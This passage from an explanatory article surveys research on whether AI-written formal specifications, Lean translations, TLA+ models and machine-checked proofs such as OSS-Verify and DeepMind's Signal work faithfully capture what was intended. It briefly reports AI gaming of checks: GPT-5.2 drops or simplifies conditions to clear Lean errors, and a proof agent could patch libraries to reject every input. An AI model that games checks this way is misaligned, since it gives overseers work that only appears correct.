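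Zhang and colleagues also switched the agent's tools on and off to see where the errors came from. Without any tools, 54 translations compiled and the judges accepted 45 of them. When GPT-5.2 could see Lean's error messages and try again, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127. Accepted translations nearly tripled, but those that compiled and failed the judges rose from 9 to 76. The model can clear an error message by fixing the faulty condition, but also by dropping the condition or replacing it with something simpler. Among runs with error messages, the judges accepted 82.9% of the translations that took one or two steps and 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24. Harder statements take longer anyway, but without error messages the acceptance rate fell much less, from 34.5% to 18.9%.

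Newer models do far better on these textbooks. With one attempt each and no tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced Lean that compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements. GPT-5.2, which graded the translations, accepted 83.3% for each model. Two other AI reviews of the 54 rejected translations found only four real errors and attributed most of the other rejections to grading mistakes by GPT-5.2. In nine cases where GPT-5.2 graded the two models' translations differently, Lean proofs showed that the translations were equivalent.

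A judge's rejections become less reliable as the translator improves. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 10% of faithful translations and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of the translations are unfaithful, 79% of its rejections are correct, but if 1% are unfaithful, only 8% are.

It is too early to say that the newest models have solved the problem. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, the textbooks are public and may have been in the training data, and Claude Opus 5.5 took part in reviewing its own work. Meaning that depends on distant context is also hard to check. One textbook says early on that F stands for the real or the complex numbers. A translation of a later theorem covered only the complex numbers, and it stayed in an expert-curated collection until other experts corrected it. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, Feng,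 Mao and colleagues (2026) gathered 460 translations with such context and asked models to mark the faulty parts. GPT-6 Astra found all the faults in only 34.3% of the faulty translations. In a separate set without the context, the best result for recognising that a case could not be decided was 28.2%.

Mohammad and Sheikh propose a check that doesn't rely on reading. Their program generates other statements that the original should imply, or that should imply the original, and uses Lean to check whether the translation has the same relations to them. In a test that included statements with deliberately changed meanings, the program detected 89.6% of the changed statements and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the faithful ones. An AI judge detected 63.3% of the changed statements. But a model also has to translate the extra statements, so a misreading that affects them all could go undetected.

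### Erdős problem 124

In rare cases the error is in the original. In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, wrote a Lean proof of a statement listed as open on a website of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Nguyễn (2025) started a discussion of the proof, *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, on the Lean community's forum. Within an hour the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for someone to confirm the statement "before everyone goes crazy". Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, then explained that Erdős had posed two versions of the problem and that Aristotle had solved the easier one.

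The problem concerns sets of bases d for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, such as 3, 4 and 7, where 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. In the easier version, the question is whether every sufficiently large number is a sum of distinct powers of these bases, including the zeroth power, 1, of each base. The available numbers are then 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. By Brown's criterion, every whole number is a sum of entries from such a list, each used at most once, if the list starts with 1 and each later entry is at most one more than the sum of all earlier entries.

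The condition always holds. If x is the next entry, the earlier powers of each base d add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). The fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, so the earlier entries together add up to at least x − 1. In the harder version, from a 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li, the sums may not use the 1s, so the argument fails because the list no longer starts with 1.

Boris Alexeev of Harmonic, who ran Aristotle on the problem, described the Lean statement as a faithful version of "(a strengthening of)" the conjecture on the website, according to Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*. His description appears to be right. Mindplex also quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who attributed the fault to Erdős's own wording, which omitted a key hypothesis. Tao added that nobody had noticed the omission until Alexeev applied Aristotle.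 Bloom traced the easier version to two 1997 problem collections and suggested, as pure speculation, that Erdős might have miswritten the problem there.

A perfect comparison of the Lean code with the website would therefore have found no error. People looked harder at the statement partly because the proof was so short. A misstatement gives that clue only if it makes the problem much easier, and only people with some idea of how hard the problem should be will notice. The wording of the formal statement now matters even more, because Epoch AI, a research organisation, has built a benchmark in which a model must prove or disprove open conjectures exactly as written in Lean.

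### A model of Etcd that came from a textbook protocol

Software engineers may also want to translate an existing program into a model, which lists the states the program can be in and the actions that lead from one state to the next. A model checker can then search the model for errors. Unlike a specification, which should not copy the program's bugs, the model has to describe what the code does, including its bugs, or it cannot help anyone find them.

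*SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for this task built from eleven pieces of real software. One is Etcd, a data store that uses a protocol called Raft to keep the copies on its servers in agreement. AI systems write the models in TLA+, a language that companies such as Amazon and Microsoft use for such designs. In a later ACM SIGOPS article, *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA*, the team describes asking Claude for a model of Etcd. The result compiled, ran in the model checker and looked polished, but it was essentially the model from the appendix of the original Raft paper and had very little to do with Etcd's own code. The 2005 model of the Wi-Fi handshake was similarly far removed from real devices.

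Compiling or running a model doesn't reveal this, because a textbook model does both very well. The team therefore compares the model with recorded runs of the real program. Engineers add logging commands to the program, run it, and cut the record into short pieces, each containing an action and the states before and after it. The model checker then tests whether the same action in the model can lead from the first state to the second. Each action gets its own pass rate, so an engineer can see which actions differ between the model and the code.

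A model of ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates groups of servers, failed this comparison in two ways. The servers elect a leader by exchanging votes in rounds. Suppose a server has stored its neighbour's vote for candidate 2, and the neighbour then votes for candidate 3 in a new round. ZooKeeper overwrites the old vote. The model, written by a version of Claude Sonnet, kept both votes, a pattern common in textbooks. It therefore reached a state with two votes from one neighbour, whereas the recorded state has one.

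The other failure involved a server in round 1 that receives a message from round 2. The real server first moves to round 2 and then processes the message. The model accepted a message only if its round was no later than the server's own, so it could not reproduce a step that ZooKeeper takes in every election.

Leading AI systems in the 2026 article scored near 100% on syntax but averaged about 46% on agreement with the recorded runs. They averaged 41% on a further test of whether the formal model has the properties the system should have, such as that two threads never hold the same lock at once. Nearly every AI system did well on simple locks, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 25% overall on two of the distributed systems.

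Recorded runs, like a set of correct outputs, can show that a model forbids something the program does, but a model that allowed every possible step would agree with all of them. The property test is meant to catch such a model, but it can do so only if somebody has written down the right property. Recordings also cannot be used to check how the model represents code that never ran. In one test, the program never acquired a lock in a particular way, so the comparison could not check that part of the model. A record may also simplify the state too far, for instance by keeping only the length and last entry of a log when an action depends on an entry in the middle.

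Part of the remedy is to make the AI work from the code instead of from memory. In 2025 an early version of the agent Specula translated Etcd's code statement by statement. With Claude Sonnet 4, this raised agreement from 7.69% to 15.38%. By 2026, according to ACM SIGOPS, Specula had achieved full scores for agreement and properties on all the benchmark's current tasks. The same team builds the agent and the benchmark, and a full score covers only the behaviour in the recordings. Still, the improvement suggests that AI systems can model real software closely when their errors are identified by an external check, here a comparison with a record of what the program did.

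## Whether people and models can judge a specification by reading it

Without tests or recorded runs to compare a specification with, a person or a model has to read it and judge whether it expresses the requirement. Engineers often recommend formal specifications because people can read them, but few have checked how well people understand them. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, found 25 publications claiming that people can interpret specifications in temporal logic, a family of languages for stating when things must happen. None had tested the claim on readers.

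### Sixty-two people and a game of capture the flag

Siu and colleagues ran such a test with 62 people. Each participant saw the starting position of a simple capture-the-flag game and a specification that limited the blue team's moves. Participants had to decide whether every permitted plan wins the game for blue, some permitted plan lets blue lose (the specification is too weak), or no plan can meet the specification (it is too strong).

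Participants got 45% of the answers right on average, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. But half of the specifications were valid, so someone who called every specification valid without reading it would have scored about 50%.

Participants did tend to judge specifications valid. They were right about valid specifications more often than not, but usually wrong about those that let blue lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that many people looked for a winning plan and stopped when they found one, although a single losing plan makes the specification invalid.

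Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They preferred the text, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats. Participants more familiar with formal methods tended to score slightly higher (rank correlation 0.28). The 13 who knew the field well were very confident, and just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

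An experienced engineer working on a familiar system would probably score higher than 45%. Most participants were new to formal methods, all were new to the game, and a wrong answer lost them only a 67-cent bonus. The bias towards approval is more worrying, because it also appears in studies of people with more training.

### What "until" means

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, tested people who had already learned linear temporal logic, which describes a sequence of steps with words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The idea for the study came from a research talk whose introduction to the logic contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. Participants translated short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas, with these shares of wrong answers:

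| Participants | Formula into English | English into formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students (2021) | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers (2021) | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students (2022) | 24% | 47% |

Training seems to help, since the researchers made fewer mistakes, but they still misread about one formula in seven. Reading was easier than writing for every group, which favours having an AI write the formula and a person review it, although these formulas were only a line long.

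Many of the misreadings involved "until". On a panel of coloured lights, "Red until Blue" means that the blue light comes on at some point and the red light stays on up to then. About half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 thought at some point that blue might never come on. Others thought that red must go off when blue comes on, as "until" suggests in everyday English, but the formula doesn't require this. Someone with this second misconception could approve "the lift door is closed until the lift arrives" as a complete rule, although it allows the door to stay closed after the lift has arrived.

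Experts also wrote specifications that were too weak. Two formal methods researchers were asked to specify that the red light is on in exactly one step. They wrote a formula meaning "at some point red is on, and after that it is always off". A light that flashes three times and then stays off satisfies this formula, because red is on at the third flash and always off after it.

Greenman and colleagues also showed participants a formula with a single sequence of steps and asked whether the sequence satisfied it. Siu and colleagues reanalysed these answers and found higher accuracy than in their own experiment, where people had to consider every permitted plan. Right answers clearly outnumbered wrong ones in all but one set of answers, which concerned sequences that violated the formula.

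### Eighty-six programmers and AI-written postconditions

Temporal logic is unfamiliar to most programmers, so its notation could explain these results. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, removed that difficulty by using postconditions in ordinary Python. Their participants were 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals. Each participant judged ten postconditions written by an older OpenAI model, half of which were incorrect. Each postcondition came with a short function and its English description, and participants could assume that the function was correct.

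Participants approved 74% of the correct postconditions and 51% of the incorrect ones, so they were no better than chance at recognising incorrect ones. At these rates, if half of the postconditions a reviewer sees are incorrect, about 41% of those they approve will be incorrect. Average confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both right and wrong answers, and experience with Python or assertions did not predict accuracy.

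The gap between the two kinds of postcondition was widest for a function that returns the sorted common elements of two lists, without repeats. The incorrect postcondition required the result to equal the sorted list of all items in the first list that also occur in the second and occur exactly once in the result. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right result is [1]. The postcondition rejects this result because 1 meets both conditions and appears twice in the first list, so [1] is compared with [1, 1]. Only 10% of participants noticed that the postcondition was incorrect.

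For the same function, 92% of participants accepted the correct postcondition, which requires the result to be sorted, free of repeats and made up only of items that occur in both lists. It always accepts an empty list, as does the GPT-4 specification that experts had labelled "strong". Kaufman and Murali called a postcondition correct if it never rejects a right result, so these participants answered correctly. But a correct postcondition can still be too weak to rely on. Participants also rated how completely each postcondition described the function. For the correct postconditions, these ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.18 with the share of bugs that the postcondition could detect.

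Most of the postconditions came with an English comment explaining them. Accurate comments did not significantly improve participants' judgement. With comments that left out a condition, confidence was higher than with no comment, but accuracy was lower (54% compared with 63%). The difference in accuracy could be chance, but participants did significantly worse with incomplete comments than with accurate ones.

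Ten other programmers thought aloud while judging five postconditions each. Most compared the description with the postcondition part by part, which works well when a part is plainly missing, such as a check that all inputs are whole numbers, but badly when every part is present and one means something slightly different. Trying an example would often have exposed the error, but participants mostly looked for a counterexample only after they suspected an error.

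### Questions about cases instead of formulas

A tool can supply the example instead. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, which asks the user about concrete cases before showing any code. Suppose a function should return true if a text consists of two runs of lowercase letters joined by an underscore. A language model writes many candidate programs and tests, and TiCoder runs every test on every program. Some candidates accept "aa_bb_cc" and others reject it, so TiCoder asks the user whether the function should return true for it. If the user says no, TiCoder discards the candidates that accept it.

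TiCoder chooses the test that divides the candidates most evenly. If p programs pass a test and f programs fail it, the score of the test is

min(p, f) / max(p, f).

If 50 of 100 candidates pass a test and 50 fail, the test scores 1, and either answer removes half of the candidates. If 90 pass and 10 fail, it scores 0.11, because one of the two answers would remove only 10. A test on which all candidates agree scores 0.

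In the user study, 15 people each worked on three tasks. (Six came from industry and nine from academia, although Lahiri describes them all as professional developers.) Each task had five candidate programs, and participants had to say which one, if any, was correct. They did one task without questions, one with two yes-or-no questions and one in which they supplied the expected outputs themselves:

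| Assistance | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Yes-or-no questions about two cases | 84% |
| Supplying the output for two cases | 64% |

The improvement from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, and participants also reported much less mental effort. The improvement to 64% was not significant. Answering the questions didn't make the tasks take longer overall.

These figures probably overstate what TiCoder would do in practice. Fakhoury and colleagues chose the questions in advance so that right answers would remove one or two wrong programs. Participants therefore had only three or four programs left to inspect, which would have made the task easier even if they had learned nothing from the questions. Participants judged short programs rather than formal specifications.

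The gap between the two kinds of question may also reflect the bias towards approval. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For [1, 2, 4, 6] the answer is 0. Every participant whom TiCoder asked to confirm 0 said yes. When participants had to supply the number themselves, half wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues acknowledge that some of these people might have approved 3 if TiCoder had suggested it. A suggested answer saves effort, but it hides confusion about the requirement, which an open question would reveal.

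### What the cases cannot reveal

TiCoder only asks about differences between the candidates. If a user wants every repeated number removed from a list and all the candidates keep one copy of each, every test of this behavior scores 0, and the score gives no reason to ask about it. The same model writes all the candidates, so they may well share a misreading.

A test that divides the candidate programs evenly can also be useless. One test checked the share of zeros in an empty list, which is undefined because it requires dividing by zero. Of 80 candidate programs, 8 passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed. TiCoder ignores crashes, so the test scored 8/11, the highest of all the tests. The right answer was "undefined", which removes no programs. A wrong answer is worse because it removes every correct program.

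*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) applies the same idea to specifications. Its program lists every temporal logic formula up to a certain size, sometimes millions of them, and shows the user sequences of events that satisfy one formula but not another. In one example, a robot picks up objects and delivers them. One formula requires a delivery after every pickup, and another also forbids a second pickup before that delivery. The sequence "pickup, pickup, deliver" satisfies only the first, so a user who rejects it chooses the stricter formula without reading either.

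Listing all the formulas avoids TiCoder's dependence on what a model suggests. In tests with 36 target formulas, the program always found the right one when it compared all the candidates. It started with ten examples and then asked fewer than seven questions on average. But Roy and Huang used a simulated user who judged every sequence correctly, and the formulas were small. The sequences can also contain only events that someone has listed. The 2005 model of the Wi-Fi handshake had no event for installing a key, so no question could have shown a device installing the same key twice.

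### Translating the formula back into English

A model can compare a specification with its requirement without asking the user anything. The simplest way is to show it both texts and ask whether they agree. In the Verus experiment, the AI judge that did this missed 26% of the faulty specifications. *claimcheck*, published in October 2026, divides the work between two models. The first translates the formal text into English without seeing the requirement, a step called back-translation. The second, the judge, compares that translation with the requirement without seeing the formal text.

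The benchmark for this method has 3,234 pairs, each with a requirement and a formal text in Dafny or one of three proof languages. Some pairs are unfaithful because one side was deliberately changed, for example by adding a precondition that one of two numbers to be swapped must be 0. About a third of the pairs contain a formal text rewritten without changing its meaning, so a judge gains nothing by rejecting every text that looks edited.

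The score is the average of two percentages, the share of faithful pairs accepted and the share of unfaithful pairs rejected. A judge that always gives the same answer scores 50. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as translator and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge, the scores were:

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model sees both texts | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| One model sees both texts and a list of harmless rewrites | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
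| Back-translation, and the judge also sees the formal text | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| Back-translation, and the judge sees only English | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

Also showing the judge the formal text lowered the score by 1.4 to 4.5 points, which is surprising because the judge had more information.

### Why hiding information can help

Hiding the requirement from the translator and hiding the formal text from the judge prevent different mistakes. A translator who knows that a program should swap two numbers expects to read about swapping, and may leave an odd precondition out of the translation. When *claimcheck* gave the translator the requirement, the share of unfaithful pairs that the judge rejected fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points.

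Hiding the formal text from the judge mainly prevents false alarms. A double negation or an added "and true" looks suspicious in a formula but disappears in a good translation. Showing the judge the formal text lowered its acceptance rate for faithful pairs by 10 to 12 points in the three proof languages. That alone would have lowered the average score by 5 to 6 points, but the average fell by only 3.1 to 4.5, so the judge must also have caught slightly more of the unfaithful pairs.

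The method with the best average score may therefore not be the best one for a reviewer. On Lean, back-translation rejected 88.4% of the unfaithful pairs, while a single model given both texts and the list of harmless rewrites rejected 95.9% but raised many more false alarms. A reviewer of an encryption library might accept the extra false alarms to avoid missing a fault.

Stronger judges gain less from back-translation. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 91.4 to 94.8 when it was simply shown both texts, and with back-translation it scored within a point of its result with the list of harmless rewrites. For two weaker judges, back-translation added 6 to 27 points over the simple comparison. All these judges could see the formal text, so the results don't show whether hiding it would help a strong judge.

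The benchmark's errors are also easier to detect than many real ones. In Isabelle and Rocq, most of the unfaithful statements are negations of the original. An earlier comparison that claimcheck's developers cite had more natural errors, because it used Lean statements written by a model and labelled by hand. On a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, back-translation scored 0.65 and showing a judge both texts scored 0.85. That experiment used an older model, but it is a reason to doubt that back-translation is always better.

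### What each method leaves to the person

The GPT-4 specification for the common elements of two lists, which accepts results with elements missing, is a useful test of all three methods. Readers tend to approve it because each of its conditions is true of the right answer. If a tool instead shows them the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] with the result [2], almost anyone will object that the 3 is missing. The tool will find this case if at least one of its candidates requires the 3. A back-translation would put "every item in the result is in both lists" next to "return the elements that both lists have in common", and a capable model would probably notice the difference without the user's help.

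Back-translation is less useful when the requirement is unclear. A judge could accept either reading of "remove duplicates", whereas a single example lets the user choose between them. A back-translation may also repeat a misleading term, such as "inverse" in the faulty Lean statement about matrices, and so match the textbook even though the Lean statement does not.

It therefore makes sense to have models compare the texts first, which takes none of the user's time, and then ask the user about cases where plausible specifications differ. When a mistake would have serious consequences, open questions are better than suggested answers. A person's approval after reading the formula adds little evidence that it is correct unless they have also looked for cases it gets wrong.

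None of this helps much if the requirement, the specification and all the candidates omit the same thing.

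## Crash-freedom proofs for 123 open-source libraries

Nearly everyone who uses a software library wants it not to crash, so a person can write the specification "this program never crashes" without knowing what the program is for, and a tool can even generate it. In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification startup Theorem reported crash-freedom proofs for 123 open-source libraries in a project called OSS-Verify. Claude wrote the proofs, about 180 million lines of Rocq according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report.

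### From a fuzz test to a theorem

The specifications came from fuzz tests that the libraries' developers had already written. A fuzz test is a short piece of code that takes random bytes from a fuzzer and passes them to some of the library's functions. The fuzzer runs the test repeatedly to find crashes. Many projects maintain such tests for OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software.

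Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how the project turned a test into a theorem:

1. A compiler combines the library and the test into a single program for RISC-V processors. In C and C++ code it also inserts checks that stop the program at an invalid memory access. Without them, a program that reads past the end of a buffer often carries on with whatever it finds there.
2. A tool combines the compiled program with Theorem's models of the processor and of a Linux process, and generates the statement to prove. Nobody writes any part of it by hand.
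3. Claude writes a proof, and Rocq's proof checker checks it.

For a compiled program T, the statement is roughly

for all x and e: size(x) < 64 MB ⇒ T, run on x in e, ends normally.

Here x is the input, and e covers the memory layout and the operating system's responses, as far as the model describes them. Ending normally rules out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions (conditions a program checks as it runs). It also rules out running forever, which Hoare's form of specification permits. The 64 MB limit is unrelated to what the libraries do, and raising it requires regenerating the statement and repeating the proof.

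The project proved 239 such statements, one for each test. A typical program had 18,000 machine instructions, and its proof ran to about 600,000 lines, or 33 lines per instruction. The phrase "bounded no-crash properties" in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the result better than "verified libraries".

### A property that fits almost any program

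Crash-freedom is a generic property, meaning that it makes sense for almost any program. Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* shows how it differs from a property specific to one program. Before proving anything about Binder, a Linux driver rewritten in Rust, the company asked Binder's maintainer what was worth proving. The maintainer answered that the code must not panic (stop abruptly) on any input from a user's program, and that its cleanup of objects must exactly match what it has translated. Anyone could have suggested the first property without having seen Binder, but suggesting the second requires knowing which objects Binder translates and when it should release them.

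A generic property such as crash-freedom is very weak. A parser can satisfy it while reading the number 12 as 21, or while returning nothing for every input. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how the software should work, and notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

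The Python interpreter gives a rough idea of what share of bugs a crash-freedom proof would rule out. Andrews and Zhang's agents produced 418 bug reports while copying its functions into Lean. About 55 of these bugs, or 13%, can crash the interpreter or corrupt memory from ordinary Python code. Most of the others could probably remain in an interpreter proved crash-free. But an attacker would probably be most interested in the 55, so a property that covers only those is still worth proving.

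Some fuzz tests check for more than crashes. A test for a compression library may assert the round-trip property that Claude proved for lean-zip. A failed assertion counts as a failure, so the theorem then includes that property, with the same weakness.

### Bugs, patches and an easy way out

When a library had a bug that the test could trigger, the theorem was false and could not be proved, so Claude patched the library. The tool then generated a new theorem for the patched program, and Claude proved it.

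In this way Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, some of which, according to Anthropic, had gone undetected for years. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Others appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which a fuzzer is unlikely to generate. The proof covers those inputs just as it covers short ones.

If the prover can change the program, it can easily cheat by making the library reject every input, since such a library never crashes. Lim and colleagues report that the project penalised patches, logged and audited every one, and gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects. A proof of this kind can make the audit much shorter. For example, if a patch provably affects only files with a negative length field, a reviewer needs to decide only whether the library should reject those files. The reviewer still has to judge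 what the library is meant to do, but this is a much smaller task than reviewing a full specification.

The theorem also covers only the patched program. Someone who runs the original library still has the bug until its maintainers adopt the patch.

### One way of calling a library

The choice of test also limits the theorem, and Lim and colleagues criticize this severely. They construct an example with three functions that open, read from and close a byte stream. The read function should never copy more bytes than remain in the stream, but it mistakenly compares the requested number of bytes with the stream's total length.

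The fuzz test opens a stream, reads up to 64 bytes once and closes it. The whole stream remains at the first read, so the mistake makes no difference and the proof succeeds. But reading in pieces is an ordinary way to use such a library. Suppose another program opens a 64-byte stream and makes two 40-byte reads. Only 24 bytes remain at the second read, but the function copies all 40 because 40 is less than the stream's full length of 64. The last 16 bytes come from memory beyond the end of the stream.

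The example is invented, but the tests do leave out much of what real libraries offer. By November, proofs for 32 of the libraries were public. For 29 of these, Lim and colleagues calculated what share of the functions each library makes available to other programs appear in its fuzz test. The average was 22.1%, and 15 of the 29 libraries were below 10%. The figure was 58.0% for zlib and 6.5% for cJSON, which reads the JSON data format.

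These percentages don't measure how much code the proofs cover. A single call to a parser can run most of its code, so the proofs may cover more code than the low percentages indicate. But a test can also include a function and call it in only one way, as the invented test does with its read function.

### Describing every legal caller

A test that called the functions in random order would not solve this. It would soon read from a closed stream and crash through its own fault, which would make the theorem false even for a perfect library. Somebody has to say which calls are legal. Lim and colleagues propose what they call a verification harness, a test that treats its input as a list of operations and skips the illegal ones. They write the rules about order in temporal logic, for instance

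(¬read W open) ∧ G(close → X(¬read W open)).

The symbol ¬ means "not", G means "always" and X means "at the next step". W is a weak form of "until" that allows the awaited event never to happen. The rule therefore forbids reading before the first open, and after each close until the next open.

AI agents wrote the harnesses and 234 such rules from the libraries' code and documentation. A model judged the rules, and the researchers then reviewed the harnesses against the documentation. The harnesses include 89.3% of the functions on average. Lim and colleagues left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two encryption libraries with more than 2,000 functions each, because nobody could properly review a harness that large.

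Covering more callers therefore means judging intent again, and even the published example gets some of it wrong. Its harness excludes some legitimate uses, although Lim and colleagues write that a proof about a harness is "a proof about every well-behaved client". It allows only one open stream at a time, but they elsewhere count several open streams as normal use. It stores the length of a stream in one byte, so no stream is longer than 255 bytes. It also computes the length of each read as a remainder after division by 64, so no read is longer than 63 bytes, even though 64-byte reads are legal and the original test uses one. A bug that appears only in a single read from a long stream would make the original theorem false but not the new one.

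Lim and colleagues have not proved these harnesses and offer them to others as challenges. The proofs will be harder, because they must cover call sequences of any length. In the invented library, the prover would need to show that the current position never passes the end of the stream. The faulty read function breaks this condition by moving the position to 80 in a stream of 64 bytes. The harnesses are already useful without proofs, since the researchers found new bugs by using them for ordinary fuzzing.

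### The machine in the proof

Because the proofs are about compiled code, nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it, whereas the builders of seL4 originally had to trust theirs. Keles adds that one model of the processor works for programs in every language, while proofs about source code need a model of each language.

In exchange, the trusted base includes the models of the processor and the Linux process, and Keles writes that both need their own validation. It also includes the fuzz tests, Rocq's proof checker, and the compiler, operating system and hardware the checker depends on.

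An error in a shared model can undermine all 239 proofs. If the processor model returned zero when a program read from a nonexistent address, Claude could prove that the program never crashes, though a real computer would stop it. Because many proofs depend on one model, it is also more worthwhile to test that model thoroughly, as Arm did with its specification.

Even if the proofs model a RISC-V machine accurately, "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM", as Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge in a passage quoted in Leip (2026), *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*. Most people also use glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, which a program loads when it starts. The programs in the proofs instead have musl, a simpler C library, built in.

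The difference can be large. Leip compares two versions of the function that tests whether two pieces of text are equal. The musl version for RISC-V has 14 instructions, 4 of them branches. The version that glibc selected on Leip's x86 processor has 316, 45 of them jumps. A proof about the first gives no guarantee about the second. The RISC-V proof is still good evidence about the open-source library's own code, since both machines run translations of the same source, but it would not cover a bug in glibc or in the x86 compiler.

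Leip's company, Zellic, and its partner V12 have since proved a security property of a complete x86 program with glibc built in. Their theorem assumes the exact processor of their development machine, a kernel that never refuses certain requests for memory, and no interference from outside the program. It also permits a crash while glibc is starting up, before the program's own code begins. Anyone relying on the theorem has to check whether these assumptions hold on their own computer.

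The Linux model covers only single-threaded programs, so the OSS-Verify proofs also cannot rule out crashes that happen when two threads change the same data at once. OpenNET also lists dynamic linking (loading libraries when a program starts, as most programs do with glibc) and misbehaving hardware among the remaining risks.

### Richer specifications for zlib and Python

The project used more demanding specifications for two other pieces of software. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code conforms to RFC 1950, the public standard for the zlib format. A decompressor that runs without crashing but returns the wrong data would not meet this specification.

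RFC 1950 defines the correct behaviour, so nobody has to guess what the kernel's programmers meant. But the RFC is written in English, so a proof that the code follows it depends on a formal translation, which a proof of crash-freedom does not need.

Python has no comparable standard. Andrews and Zhang explain that it has a reference manual but no precise written definition, and that in practice "Python" means whatever the usual interpreter, CPython, does. The project generated an interpreter in Rust for a subset of the language and used Verus to prove that the interpreter follows a formal description of CPython's behaviour.

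That proof cannot show that the description is right. Python, for example, rounds −7 divided by 2 to −4, while C rounds it to −3. If the description used C's rule, the new interpreter would have to follow it too, and the proof would succeed. The project therefore ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both interpreters. The results agreed for 99.95% of them, and OpenNET describes the differences in the remaining 850 or so as known edge cases. A comparison like this would quickly reveal the wrong division rule if some of the random programs divide negative numbers.

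## Signal's encryption code and who approves the specification

No standard or existing program defines exactly what it means for a messaging app to keep messages private, so somebody has to write down what an attacker can do and what must stay secret. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents had proved several security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. Human experts reviewed every specification, and the project accepted only proofs of the approved versions.

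### What the agents proved

Signal encrypts messages with a library called libsignal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes proofs about the library's compiled code for 64-bit Arm processors. Because the proofs are about compiled code, nobody has to trust the compiler, as with the OSS-Verify proofs. An academic analysis had already proved properties of Signal's design in 2016, according to Newzroom dot Africa's *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs that Signal's encryption code meets its security* (2026), but a program can implement a secure design incorrectly.

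Two people who start a conversation on Signal first agree on a shared secret, even if one of them is offline. This handshake, called PQXDH, combines an older method with one meant to resist quantum computers. A second mechanism, the Triple Ratchet, then changes the encryption key with every message. Each phone computes the next key from the current one, using a function that is impractical to reverse, and deletes the old key. The phones also mix in new secrets as the two people reply to each other.

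The main properties are easy to state informally. Handshake secrecy means an attacker cannot learn the shared secret. Authentication means a message that seems to come from Alice does come from Alice. Forward secrecy means someone who steals a phone's current keys on Wednesday cannot decrypt Tuesday's messages. Post-compromise security means messages become private again some time after the theft, once the phones have mixed in secrets the thief doesn't have. A formal definition of this last property must specify when messages become private again and what the thief may do in the meantime, and people can make mistakes in specifying either.

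The project took four weeks. DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives its size as over six million lines of Lean, but the attached summary gives over three million. The paper has the most specific figure, about 6.5 million lines of proof. The proof depends on the specifications and a formal description of the processor's instructions, about 26,000 lines in total, which Lean cannot check for correctness.

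### The conditions

The theorems are about a small command-line program that uses libsignal to set up one-to-one sessions and exchange messages, as EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains. They don't cover the whole library. The exclusions include group chats, the phone apps, the use of several devices, and leaks through timing or power use, according to *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*, a report by the website VPNLab.io. Key generation is also excluded, so if a phone generated predictable keys, an attacker could read everything even though the theorems would still be true.

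DeepMind's researchers expect the results to carry over to the phone apps only if the apps run the protocol code unchanged. This is an expectation rather than a theorem because the proofs are about a program compiled for Linux, and a build for another system may contain different machine instructions. VPNLab.io cites a headline that overstates the analysis as proof that "Signal and WhatsApp encryption is secure", although the project did not examine WhatsApp's software.

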